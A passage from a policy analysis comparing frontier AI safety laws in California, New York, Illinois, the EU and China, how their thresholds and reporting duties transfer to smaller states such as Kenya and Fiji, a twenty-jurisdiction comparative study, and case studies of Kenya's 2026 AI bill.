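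Illinois enacted the third version in July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definition of catastrophic risk and New York's 72-hour deadline, but sends reports to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the maximum penalties are the same as New York's.

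Illinois's main addition is an annual independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, must see unredacted documents, and writes a report that the developer publishes with redactions. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, mainly to write a framework and comply with it, so a developer whose framework tolerates too much risk can still pass.

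New York and Illinois thus rewrote the deadlines, offices and penalties but kept the definition of catastrophe, roughly as Kahn-Freund would have expected. Both adopted California's thresholds of 50 deaths and a billion dollars in damage, although California's findings do not explain either figure. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have used $500 million for some kinds of damage.

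### The EU's systemic risk

The EU AI Act has a broader concept of harm and sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of financial loss. It defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through products other firms build on the model.

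A provider whose model exceeds the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP can try to persuade the Commission that the model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as carrying systemic risk. One criterion for designation is reach, which the Act presumes to be high when at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. That is a tiny fraction of the EU's businesses. If a country with 9,000 registered companies copied the figure, the presumption could never apply there, even if every company relied on the same model.

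The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, requires every company that signs its safety chapter to assess four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Only the first three resemble California's list. Because the Code includes manipulation, a model that persuaded millions of people to believe something false could pose a systemic risk under it even if nobody died.

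As in California, the developer is the first to judge what risk is acceptable. A signatory defines levels of risk in measurable terms, explains why it considers a given level acceptable, and releases the model only if the risk stays within that level. It then has to send its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Commission can disagree, and it can fine a provider that refuses a request to restrict or recall a model. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL adds that the AI Office can accept binding commitments from a company, which allows the office to negotiate an outcome short of a fine.

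The threshold for reporting an incident is low. Under the Act, a serious incident can be a single death, an infringement of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. The Code sets a reporting deadline of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death, and 15 for most other serious harm.

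A state that copied this chapter would be assuming it had a regulator able to argue with a frontier developer about its own model. The terms "significant impact" and "acceptable" mean little until an official has applied them to a few cases. California's law requires less judgment, so the regulator's job is easier.

### China's rules on content

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in effect since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They begin with rules on what content a model may generate. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent output that incites subversion or harms national unity. The Measures also prohibit discrimination and protect privacy and intellectual property. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of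 its algorithm with the authorities, chiefly the Cyberspace Administration of China.

In China, officials, not developers, define most of what is unacceptable. A February 2024 technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, which later became the basis for a national standard, lists 31 kinds of safety risk. Under it, providers should test a model on a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and the model should refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it ought not to answer. These tests are more precise than anything in California's SB 53, but they are much better at measuring whether a model avoids forbidden subjects than at measuring the danger of an autonomous cyberattack.

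The same committee's AI Safety Governance Framework comes closer to the Western frontier texts. Its second version, from September 2025, discusses loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about weapons. But the framework is guidance, so it is not illegal for a company to ignore it.

If a provider finds illegal content, it must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. The authorities can order a service to be suspended and have foreign services that break the rules blocked. These rules assume a government that controls its internet connections and employs many people to monitor speech. A state that copies them might want the power to block an unsafe foreign model without the list of forbidden subjects, but its drafters would have to separate the two deliberately.

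| Law | Which harms count | Who judges what is acceptable | Who is told of incidents | Who can act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of a listed kind | The developer | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Attorney General, with penalties up to $1 million |
| New York | As in California | The developer | Office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Attorney General, with penalties up to $1 million, then $3 million; the office can add rules |
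| Illinois | As in California | The developer, with an outside audit of compliance from 2028 | Emergency management agency and Attorney General, within 72 hours | Attorney General, with penalties up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society that affects the EU market | The developer first; the Commission can disagree | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities; mostly within 2 to 15 days under the Code | Commission, with model tests, fines up to 3 percent of turnover, and requests to restrict or recall |
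| China | Forbidden content, discrimination, and breaches of privacy or intellectual property | The state | Cyberspace Administration and other authorities | The same authorities, which can suspend a service or have a foreign one blocked |

### SB 53's thresholds in Kenya and Fiji

The table expresses California's numbers as shares of a country's population and economy to show the assumption behind them. It uses rounded national figures for 2024.

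| | United States | Kenya | Fiji |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Population | 340 million | 56 million | 0.93 million |
| Annual output (GDP) | $29 trillion | $120 billion | $6 billion |
| 50 people as a share of the population | 1 in 6.8 million | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 19,000 |
| $1 billion as a share of GDP | 0.003% | 0.8% | 17% |
| Casualty threshold at the US share | 50 | 8 | 0.14 |
| Damage threshold at the US share | $1 billion | $4.1 million | $0.2 million |

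The last two rows come from multiplying California's threshold by the ratio of the two countries' sizes. For Kenyan damage, this is $1 billion × ($120 billion ÷ $29 trillion), or about $4.1 million. Scaled the other way, a $1 billion threshold in Fiji would be equivalent to one of nearly $5 trillion in the United States.

Cyclone Winston killed 44 people in Fiji in 2016 and, by the government's estimate, did about $600 million of physical damage. If a frontier model had caused the same losses, they would have fallen well short of the damage threshold, and they would have passed the casualty threshold only if at least seven survivors had serious injuries.

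Fiji should not necessarily use the scaled numbers, because a death is not worth less in a large country. If India, with about 1.45 billion people, scaled up the American threshold in the same way, it would ignore incidents that killed 200 people, which would be hard to defend. For deaths, a fixed number is easier to justify than a share of the population, although 50 may still be the wrong number.

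The case for scaling the threshold is stronger for financial losses, because a large economy can absorb a loss that would bankrupt a small one. Even so, a threshold of $200,000 would treat a fire in a single office building as a catastrophe. Fiji's officials would do better to start from the point at which a disaster would require more hospital beds and emergency funds than the country has.

The result also depends on whether Kenya is compared with the United States or California. SB 53 is a state law, and California has about 39 million people and an output of roughly $4 trillion. With California as the base, Kenya's damage threshold would be $30 million instead of $4.1 million, and its casualty threshold would be about 72, higher than the original. A billion dollars is a much larger loss for Kenya than for either California or the United States, but these calculations do not establish that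 Kenya needs a lower casualty threshold. They also can't determine how much risk people want to accept, though surveys can help to answer that question.

### Whether harm abroad counts

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk refers to more than 50 people and to property, without requiring that either be in California or the United States. Its plain wording would require a large developer that foresees a material risk of its model helping someone kill 60 people in Mombasa to address that risk in its framework. A court might still look for a territorial limit, since American courts often presume that legislatures are concerned with events at home. But that presumption has less force because the law regulates what the company does in its own offices, such as writing a plan.

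New York's version applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Harm that such a model causes elsewhere, for example in Mombasa, can count.

Property abroad is valued at local prices, however. Suppose a cyberattack started fires that destroyed 10,000 homes. If each home were worth $500,000, the loss would be $5 billion, five times the $1 billion threshold. If each were worth $20,000, the loss would be $200 million, and the attack would not meet the damage test even though the same number of families had lost their homes. A drafter could avoid this by adding a second test, based on the number of homes destroyed or the number of people left without electricity for a week, for example.

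The EU's definition is geographically narrower because it requires a significant impact on the EU market, and the Act requires providers to assess systemic risks "at Union level". A risk confined to East Africa may not qualify. If Kenya copied the definition and replaced "Union" with "Kenya", it would formally protect Kenyans, but the provider's duties under EU law would stay the same. China's Measures are also domestic in scope. They do not cover a Chinese service available only outside mainland China, or a model that a user in Nairobi downloads and runs on a local computer.

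A dependent state gets some protection from California's law without copying it, because the frameworks and model reports are public and officials in Nairobi can read them now. Developers must list the languages a model supports in these reports, so a Kenyan ministry can check whether Swahili is included. But they need not disclose whether they ran their safety tests in Swahili. Copying the publication duty would add little unless the state also required something new, such as the results of those tests.

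### Reports that stay with the home authorities

A foreign ministry can't easily get California's incident reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law. State officials may share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but foreign governments aren't on the list. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymized annual summary of incidents. If a model caused deaths in Kenya, Kenya's government might learn from that summary that California had a report on the case.

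The 24-hour rule for imminent danger gives developers more choice about whom to notify. They must tell "an authority" with jurisdiction that suits the incident, and the rule does not limit this to American agencies. If the danger were in Kenya, a company could comply by calling the police in Nairobi, but it could probably also comply by calling only the FBI and relying on diplomats to inform Kenya.

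New York's wording is better for outsiders. Its office has discretion to send incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments to "other governmental entities". The clause neither mentions nor excludes foreign governments, so a dependent state could ask New York for an information-sharing agreement. Illinois kept California's shorter list.

If Kenya copied the reporting duty, developers would have to report to its government directly, but enforcement would depend on Kenya's power over the company. California's statute on recognising foreign money judgments does not cover fines or other penalties, so a Kenyan court that fined a developer with no assets in Kenya could not count on California to help collect the money.

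Illinois also borrowed its law and is not a centre of frontier development, but its copy is likely to work much better than Kenya's would. The companies have customers and business throughout the United States and can hardly leave Illinois out of a national service. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws of Illinois, California and New York together as a de facto national compliance standard. Lawmakers estimate that the three states have about 20 percent of the US population but 40 percent of its AI market, according to Capitol News Illinois. Small countries would gain some of this leverage if several of them adopted the same text, as Illinois does from California and New York.

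The American laws also contain a provision that dependent states could borrow more easily. All three let a developer meet the incident-reporting rules by complying with an equivalent federal standard, if the state has designated one. New York also requires the developer to send the state's office a copy of each federal report at the same time. A Kenyan law could likewise require any developer selling in Kenya to forward the reports it files in California when an incident affects Kenyans. This would mean little extra work for the company, though it might object to sharing secrets with a ministry that could not protect them. Another bill introduced in the Illinois General Assembly would also have accepted a foreign standard, letting a developer meet part of its duties by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which covers codes of practice.

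### Source laws that change after others copy them

A copied law stays the same unless someone amends it, while the source continues to change. For example, a state that modeled its law on the June 2025 version of New York's bill would have a casualty threshold of 100 and a ban on unreasonably risky releases, both of which New York has since dropped.

The EU has made larger changes. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes it as the first formal amendment of the AI Act. The regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028 (CADE, *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*). It also weakened companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI, and banned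 systems for making realistic intimate images of people without their consent.

According to the regulation's preamble, the reason for the delay was that compliance had become more burdensome than legislators expected. The technical standards meant to tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national bodies meant to assess their products. The 2024 Act had assumed that both would be ready on time, and they were not, even in some of the world's richest countries. A dependent state that enacted the same duties with the original dates would be relying on unfinished standards, and would probably have fewer assessors than the EU.

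The delay did not cover the rules for general-purpose models, as the National Law Review points out, and the AI Office gained powers. It now exclusively supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or another company in its group. Before the amendment, the system and the model had to come from the same provider. So the Omnibus is poor evidence that the EU has lost confidence in its frontier rules, but it does suggest that a state should check which chapter it is copying and whether that chapter has ever been in operation.

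In the United States, the change under discussion concerns the central assumption of SB 53. The news site Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), describes three major proposals in Congress as of 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None is law, and all would leave stronger state laws in place.

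If Congress passed one of these bills, federal officials could overrule a developer's judgment that its model was safe enough. A country that had copied SB 53 would still leave that judgment to the developer. Copying the federal law as well would not help if the country couldn't enforce it against the developer before the model's release.

California expects its definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer to become outdated, so from January 2027 its Department of Technology must review them every year and recommend changes. As part of the review, it must look for definitions that outsiders can verify. A state that copies the law needs a similar review, or it can refer in its own law to California's threshold "as amended". The reference would keep the threshold current with almost no work. But if Kenya used it, California's legislators could change Kenyan law without any Kenyan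 having voted on the change, and Kenya's courts might not allow that.

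## Comparing what twenty jurisdictions have adopted

California, the EU and China wrote many of the texts that other governments consult. In June and July 2026, Schwab and colleagues read the AI laws, guidance, strategies and pending bills of nineteen governments and the EU. Most of the twenty jurisdictions cover the same subjects in similar words. But few have adopted the duties on developers at the core of the Californian and European laws, and the duties they do impose often rely on existing regulators and statutes.

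### How the study worked

Four of the nineteen governments are in Europe (France, Germany, Switzerland and the UK), four in the Americas (Brazil, Canada, Chile and Peru) and three in Africa (Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa). The others are Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The researchers gathered 101 documents, all published by 30 July 2026. To qualify, a document had to define general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI, or respond to a risk specific to such models. They then searched each document for provisions in four areas:

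- systemic risk assessment, in which someone works out whether AI could cause serious harm or disrupt a whole sector;
- evaluation and verification, in which someone tests a model or product, or checks claims about it;
- prohibitions, together with any means of noticing a breach;
- serious incident reporting, in which someone notifies an authority after serious harm.

The researchers worked from official texts, not summaries, and generally treated each section of a document as one provision. For each of the 382 provisions they found, they recorded who has the duty, how strongly it is worded and the consequences of a breach. An outside expert then checked the findings for each jurisdiction, by interview for Canada, Chile and Japan and in writing for the rest.

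The paper also records "confirmed absences", where a complete search found nothing. This separates a country that has no reporting duty from one that nobody has checked. The paper gives 205 confirmed absences, but twenty jurisdictions and four areas make only 80 combinations, so some gaps must be counted several times, perhaps once for each document. The number of jurisdictions with a gap is therefore a better guide to gaps in national coverage.

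### Shared subjects, few binding duties

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas. The paper's conclusion gives fifteen, leaving out subnational rules. South Africa is the only jurisdiction with no provisions in any area, since its government withdrew a draft AI policy in April 2026. But a jurisdiction needs only one provision for an area to count, and that provision can be in a bill. Chile covers three areas with a single bill that has not passed, and Kenya covers all four without any binding law. Only the EU, the UK, Australia, Japan and Brazil have more than one provision in every area.

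Governments that address the same risk can write rules with little in common. For example, no two of the following four provisions on loss of control share a threshold. Ethics guidelines in the UAE say AI should not hurt or deceive people autonomously. The Australian state of New South Wales asks its agencies about limits on self-replication and whether they can shut a system down. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions, and the EU's Code of Practice tells companies not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable.

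Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 percent, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of them, Brazil 18, the UK 12 and South Korea eight. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own. Nine are Japan, Israel, Switzerland, Kenya, Chile, Nigeria, South Africa, and France and Germany, which EU law binds directly. The tenth is presumably the UAE, whose only binding provisions come from a financial free zone in Dubai. An expert reviewer attributed Switzerland's near-total lack of rules to its reliance on the EU AI Act's reach beyond the EU's borders.

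The 22 percent figure overstates how much binding law applies to frontier developers. Brazil's 18 provisions come from criminal law, court administration and election rules. The UK's 12 come from the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none of them imposes a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model.

Only the EU and South Korea make a duty depend on a property of the model itself, and they draw the line in different places. The EU would presume that a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations carried systemic risk, but Korea's rules for the most powerful models would not apply to it. Fifteen other jurisdictions define some kind of general-purpose AI, using either a written description or the content a model produces, such as text or images. Three-quarters of the binding documents contain no such definition. Governments have mostly written their definitions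 into guidance and strategies, where a mistake has the fewest consequences.

Evaluation is a common subject, with 136 provisions, but 90 of them provide for self-assessment and only 30 allow for an independent third party, with some offering a choice. Most specify a kind of test but not what result would count as failure. Only two specify a test of "human uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could already do, although this is the obvious way to find out whether the model gives expert-level help with a weapon. One is in the EU's Code of Practice and the other in the UK AI Security Institute's description of its own testing.

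Six of the 136 evaluation provisions are binding. Two of those six, Article 55 of the EU AI Act and Article 30 of Korea's AI Basic Act, require companies to evaluate the models they build. The Korean article contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes such a duty.

The popularity of self-assessment is weak evidence that jurisdictions copied an assumption from California, which also leaves the main judgment about risk to the developer. Self-assessment is the easiest choice for any government with few people able to test a model, and regulators used it in other industries long before frontier AI.

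Incident reporting has the most gaps. Ten jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, and the rest have only 27 provisions in total. Schwab and colleagues argue that an enforceable duty must specify who receives the report, what event triggers it, when it is due and what happens if nobody sends it. Only three provisions set both a deadline and a consequence. Two are in EU law, and the third applies to Brazil's courts. No model provider in the sample has a binding duty to report serious AI incidents to any government outside the EU.

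### Duties routed through older regulators

The 101 documents name 144 public bodies that play some part in governing AI. Four in five existed before they took on AI, and only nine are dedicated AI regulators. Most of the others are ministries, sectoral regulators such as financial supervisors, and data protection authorities. They often use powers and procedures developed for other purposes.

| Jurisdiction | Existing regime | Who it applies to | What the rule or guidance asks for |
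| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea | Financial supervision | Financial companies | Immediate reports of AI incidents that could grow into a systemic risk |
| Israel | Anti-money-laundering rules | Banks and other reporting bodies | Reports of suspicions arising from generative AI or deepfakes |
| India | Computer emergency response | Organisations that report cyber incidents | Reports of AI-assisted attacks within six hours |
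| UAE | Central bank supervision | Licensed financial institutions | A yearly outside review of AI suppliers' cybersecurity |
| Japan | Government procurement | Companies selling to the government | Evidence that generative AI meets the government's requirements |
| Brazil | Court administration | Courts | Reports of adverse events involving generative AI within 72 hours |

When a Korean bank reports an AI incident to its financial supervisor, it uses the channel it already uses for other incidents, so Korea did not need to copy one from the EU. That channel reflects the assumptions of Korean financial regulation, including that the harm will appear at a licensed company and that this company should answer for it, even if it only bought the model.

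These older assumptions can also fit AI badly, even in a country that has borrowed nothing from foreign AI laws. Suppose a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and several people died. If the country's only reporting duties came from privacy, cybersecurity and financial law, nobody would have to report the deaths, because there would be no leak of personal data, no interruption of service and no suspicious payment.

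An older domestic law may itself have been copied from abroad. Many countries based their anti-money-laundering rules on the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, and many privacy laws follow the GDPR. A foreign assumption can therefore enter AI governance through a statute that officials have long regarded as their own. Such an assumption is probably less risky than a newly imported one, since a regulator that has applied a rule for years has had time to discover where it fails.

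Existing regulators also have power over the firms they supervise. Kahn-Freund's account of legal transplants suggests that a borrowed reporting duty needs this kind of power behind it. None of the five financial-sector documents in the study is a statute, but 15 of their 21 provisions come from supervisors that can act against firms that ignore those provisions. For example, a bank that disregards guidance from the UAE's central bank risks losing its licence.

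The disadvantage of relying on existing institutions is that a financial supervisor, for example, has authority only over the firms it licenses. The study includes 97 provisions from documents that govern a single sector, such as finance or health. Only four call for an evaluation of the general-purpose model itself, and none of the four is enforceable. Schwab and colleagues hypothesize that reliance on existing institutions explains why most governments regulate the use of AI and few regulate its development.

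States that draw on the EU AI Act mostly use parts that were not written for frontier models. Outside Korea, governments have adopted the Act's classification of high-risk systems, but none has adopted its classification of general-purpose models by name. The EU has postponed its own high-risk duties, so these governments are borrowing from a chapter with hardly any record of enforcement.

### Guidance that works as an order

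Japan has 25 provisions in five documents, and none of them is binding law. Some still leave companies little choice. A supplier can legally ignore the government's June 2026 guideline on buying generative AI, but then it can't expect to win the contract. The guideline has suppliers complete check sheets and calls for verification before a system goes into use and again after a major model update.

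A Japanese expert told the researchers that ministry guidance means "obey", a claim that also covers companies that sell nothing to the state. The expert gave the example of how telecommunications suppliers were screened on national-security grounds. The government's guidance named no company, but the industry understood which supplier it meant.

This claim comes from one anonymous interviewee, and the study has no data on compliance. But it includes similar cases from elsewhere. In Chile, the consumer agency recommended that companies disclose their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI. In Canada, by contrast, an expert said that the voluntary code has little influence because the major frontier developers have not signed it. Guidance seems to work when the government that issues it already has some power over the companies,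 as Japan's does over its suppliers.

The 22 percent figure is therefore a poor measure of the pressure on companies. For the same reason, a government that copied Japan's guideline would get much less from it if the government bought little software or if its companies were used to ignoring ministries.

### How far to trust the comparison

Schwab and colleagues based their four areas and their definition of general-purpose AI partly on the EU AI Act and on texts by the G7 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The EU was therefore likely to score well. A country whose main AI rules dealt with job losses or data centres' water use would look inactive. The finding that governments cover the same subjects is weaker than it seems, because the researchers chose the subjects in advance.

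The same bias makes the finding about laws in force more convincing. Researchers looking for EU-style provisions should have found EU-style duties on developers if governments had copied them, but among laws in force outside the EU, they found such duties only in Korea.

The study cannot separate the EU's influence from that of the developers' home jurisdictions, because it leaves out the United States and China. It counted references only between documents in its sample, so it would have missed any reference to California's SB 53. Eight documents referred to the EU AI Act or its 2026 amendment, though some of the eight are probably the EU's own guidance.

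The researchers also chose the twenty jurisdictions deliberately, partly for regional spread and partly for the languages the team could read, so the results don't show that half the world's governments have no binding rules. The sample includes no very small states, which may be the most likely to adopt a foreign text whole. Fiji, for example, plans to have a national AI framework by 2027, according to Okolo and Raji.

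Language models helped extract 471 of the 587 records, which include both provisions and absences. A researcher checked each one against the original text, but outsiders can see the individual provisions only on request. The study excludes defence and national security. It also covers only what the documents require, so it can't show whether anyone sends or reads the reports.

### Measuring shared wording

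Comparing the wording of laws might seem a more direct test for copying. Silva (2024), in *Decoding Global AI Governance*, did this with 1,065 laws, bills and strategies from 64 countries, the EU and the African Union. Silva turned each document into a list of numbers, using word frequencies and language models that give words with related meanings similar numbers. The similarity of two documents, a and b, is then the cosine of the angle between their lists:

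similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (√(a₁² + a₂² + …) × √(b₁² + b₂² + …))

A comparison based on plain word counts gives two documents a score of 100 percent if they use the same words in the same proportions and zero if they share no words. The EU's texts scored 88 percent with Singapore's, 87 percent with Canada's and the African Union's, and 85 percent with Kenya's and Nigeria's. Silva concludes that the EU has had a substantial influence on AI rules worldwide.

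The scores don't support that conclusion. The EU also scored 85 percent with China, the same as with Kenya, and 81 percent with the United States. Either China borrowed from the EU as heavily as Kenya did, or 85 percent is a normal score for two governments writing about AI. To tell which, Silva would need a baseline, such as the score for documents whose drafters could not have read each other's work. The score is also the same in both directions, so it can't be used to tell who copied whom.

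The similarity score is also poor at detecting differences in legal force. "A provider must report serious incidents" and "a provider may report serious incidents" share five of their six words, so on plain word counts their similarity is 5 ÷ 6, or 83 percent, even though only the first imposes a duty. Singapore had the highest score with the EU, yet its frameworks for testing general-purpose AI are voluntary.

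*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) used a sounder design. It compared 1,804 American state and federal bills with two model bills, which are drafts that an organisation circulates in the hope that legislators will introduce them. One came from the software company Workday and the other from the Lawyers' Committee, a civil rights group. Because the possible sources were known in advance, a close match was some evidence of borrowing. A handful of bills each year resembled the Lawyers' Committee's draft, including the AI Civil Rights Act introduced in Congress in 2024. Far fewer bills resembled Workday's draft in 2025 than in 2024.

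Pham and colleagues covered only English-language US bills. Nobody appears to have published an equally sound comparison of national AI laws, so there is no reliable figure for how much of their wording comes from the EU, California or anywhere else. Even a reliable figure would not establish why laws share wording, as Siegmann and Anderljung warn. For instance, two governments with similar laws may both have drawn on the OECD, whose definition of an AI system appears in many later texts.

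### Who writes the shared vocabulary

If governments share vocabulary more than duties, it matters who chose the vocabulary. Schwab and colleagues trace the shared terms to a small set of international texts. One is the G7's 2023 Hiroshima code of conduct, which they identify as the first multilateral text specifically about the most advanced AI systems. Only five of the nineteen governments in their study belong to the G7: Canada, France, Germany, Japan and the UK.

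Okolo and Raji examined how far the "Global Majority" took part in writing such texts. They use the term for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have been socially and economically marginalised. Only four of these countries, all in Latin America, belong to the OECD. Five others, including Brazil and Egypt, also follow the OECD's 2019 AI principles. Five Latin American states helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention, but no Global Majority country had signed it by July 2025. No African state took part in the negotiations, and Cameroon and Ghana became observers only after the text was final.

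African states lost little on frontier AI by missing those negotiations. Schwab and colleagues found nothing in the convention aimed specifically at general-purpose models. Being outside the OECD probably matters more. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published an AI guide in 2024 with seven principles similar to the OECD's, although no ASEAN member belonged to the OECD. The guide also sorts AI systems by level of risk, as the EU does, but it has no category of banned uses.

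UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics had much wider participation, since the organisation has 194 member states. Latin American and Caribbean governments endorsed all ten of its principles in their 2023 Santiago Declaration. But the recommendation covers AI in general and was written before most governments had heard of frontier models. Much smaller groups wrote the rules specific to those models.

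Okolo and Raji recommend regional centres of expertise, money for delegates' travel, training for officials and rotating leadership of international bodies. Training should probably come first, since a travel budget does little for a ministry that has no trained officials to send. A larger role in drafting would not by itself give a dependent state any power over a developer.

### Whether to regulate development at all

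The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that states without a frontier developer should stop trying to influence how companies build their models. Such states can set conditions for access to their markets, but if the conditions became a real burden, developers would ask the US government to intervene. European governments already fear American retaliation. Leicht thinks the GDPR succeeded because officials developed it before technology regulation attracted much political attention, whereas AI now attracts a great deal.

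Leicht concedes that the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice is an effective tool, but doubts that it adds enough to SB 53 to justify the effort. Governments with limited influence in Washington would also have less left for their own interests if they used it to regulate frontier development. Leicht would have these governments prepare for models they can't control, for example by building defences against criminal misuse and planning for jobs and income lost to American AI companies that they cannot tax.

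The Commission has since begun to question developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is willing to use its milder powers. But Leicht predicts that enforcement will fail when it becomes expensive for a developer, and the Commission has not yet tested this by ordering a costly change to a frontier model.

Schwab and colleagues respond that most of the governments they studied already do what Leicht recommends. Most of their rules concern the use of AI, in areas such as public services, online platforms, banking and government purchasing. Of the 127 prohibitions in the sample, 90 forbid a use, 24 forbid a capability and 13 forbid an outcome. Evaluation duties are more evenly divided, with 43 falling on companies or agencies that deploy AI and 40 on providers.

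This answers only part of Leicht's argument. Much of what Leicht proposes is spending and economic strategy, and the study left out defence and policies for sharing in AI's benefits. A government may have regulated deployment by banning deepfakes in elections and still have done nothing to protect its hospitals from AI-assisted cyberattacks.

If Leicht is right, a copied duty on foreign developers will do little direct harm, because nobody will enforce it. It may still waste officials' time and create a false sense of security. Conditions on government purchases are more promising, because a state can refuse to buy a product even if it has no power over the developer. A group of states that asked for the same safety evidence could give developers a reason to produce it.

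Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have bills that would require providers to carry out assessments or testing, an approach Leicht advises against. Most of the jurisdictions in the sample with stronger AI industries have preferred voluntary rules. None of the four bills had passed by 30 July 2026.

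## Case studies of AI laws in Kenya, South Korea, Chile and Brazil

Comparing the texts of laws shows little about how a foreign rule reached a legislature or what local politicians did to it. Kenya, South Korea, Chile and Brazil have each drafted an AI law with reference to the EU's. Only South Korea had passed one by the end of July 2026, and in December a Kenyan Senate committee advised against going ahead with the country's bill.

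### What Kenya took from the EU

Senator Karen Nyamu proposed Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026 while the government was still drafting a national AI policy. According to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), the bill appeared on 19 February and had its first reading on 2 April. One of its stated purposes is to align Kenya with international AI standards. The digest also lists domestic concerns, such as lost jobs, the originality of academic work and children's use of AI.

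*Bridging global and local influences* (Onunga, 2026) compares Kenya's bill with the EU AI Act and finds a mixture of EU and local provisions. Section 25 sorts AI systems into the EU's four risk tiers (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal). Onunga counts other provisions as local, including human-rights assessments before deployment, five years of record-keeping and a new AI Commissioner. The assessments are only partly local, because the EU Act also requires a fundamental-rights assessment from public bodies and some private ones, such as lenders. The Kenyan bill requires one from every provider and deployer of a high-risk system.

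The definitions are better evidence of copying than the tiers, which the drafters could have taken from a summary of the EU Act. Oraro, a law firm in Nairobi, reproduces the bill clause by clause. The bill's definition of a provider follows the EU's almost word for word, including the phrase about marketing a system "under their own name or trademark". Its definition of a deployer has the same exception for personal, non-professional use. The definition of AI is weaker evidence, since the EU took much of its wording from the OECD.

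The drafters almost certainly copied the bill's budget clause from a second source, Kenya's own Data Protection Act of 2019, and forgot to change a title. The clause lets the new office set money aside for matters that "the Data Commissioner" thinks fit, but the Data Commissioner runs a different office, under the 2019 Act. The bill's penalty clause also cites the wrong section. It punishes offences under section 34, but the offences are in section 35.

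The drafters of Kenya's AI bill left out the EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models. *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, an analysis from the University of Nairobi (Latif, 2026), calls this the bill's most significant structural gap. If a Kenyan bank builds a credit-scoring system on an American model, the bank must assess the risks and keep records, but the American developer has no duties under the bill.

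In other places the drafters made Kenya's bill stricter than the EU Act. The EU Act lists fairly specific high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, while Kenya's bill names whole sectors, including agriculture, which is not on the EU's list. An app that told farmers when to plant could count as high-risk unless later regulations narrowed the category. Every provider and deployer, whatever the system's risk, would also have to tell users about its purpose, its limits and the steps taken against bias. Some offences in the bill carry up to two years in prison, whereas the EU Act itself prescribes no prison terms.

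Kenyan critics have tended to blame Europe for the burdens in their country's AI bill. An opinion article in The Standard, *Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill should encourage innovation, not suffocate it*, warns that the bill may import the burdens of regulating much more advanced economies. Oraro's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) argues that uniform disclosure duties could impose needless costs on a small business that uses nothing riskier than a mobile accounting app. That is a good objection, but Kenya added the uniform duty itself. The EU Act applies its disclosure rules only to particular cases, such as chatbots and deepfakes.

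### What a pre-market test requires

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must show that it meets the EU Act's requirements, a procedure called conformity assessment. Many providers can assess their own systems against technical standards. For some products, such as many medical devices that contain AI, a government-approved outside body must examine the evidence. The procedure therefore depends on people who can write the standards, people who can apply them, and an authority that can tell whether an assessor is competent.

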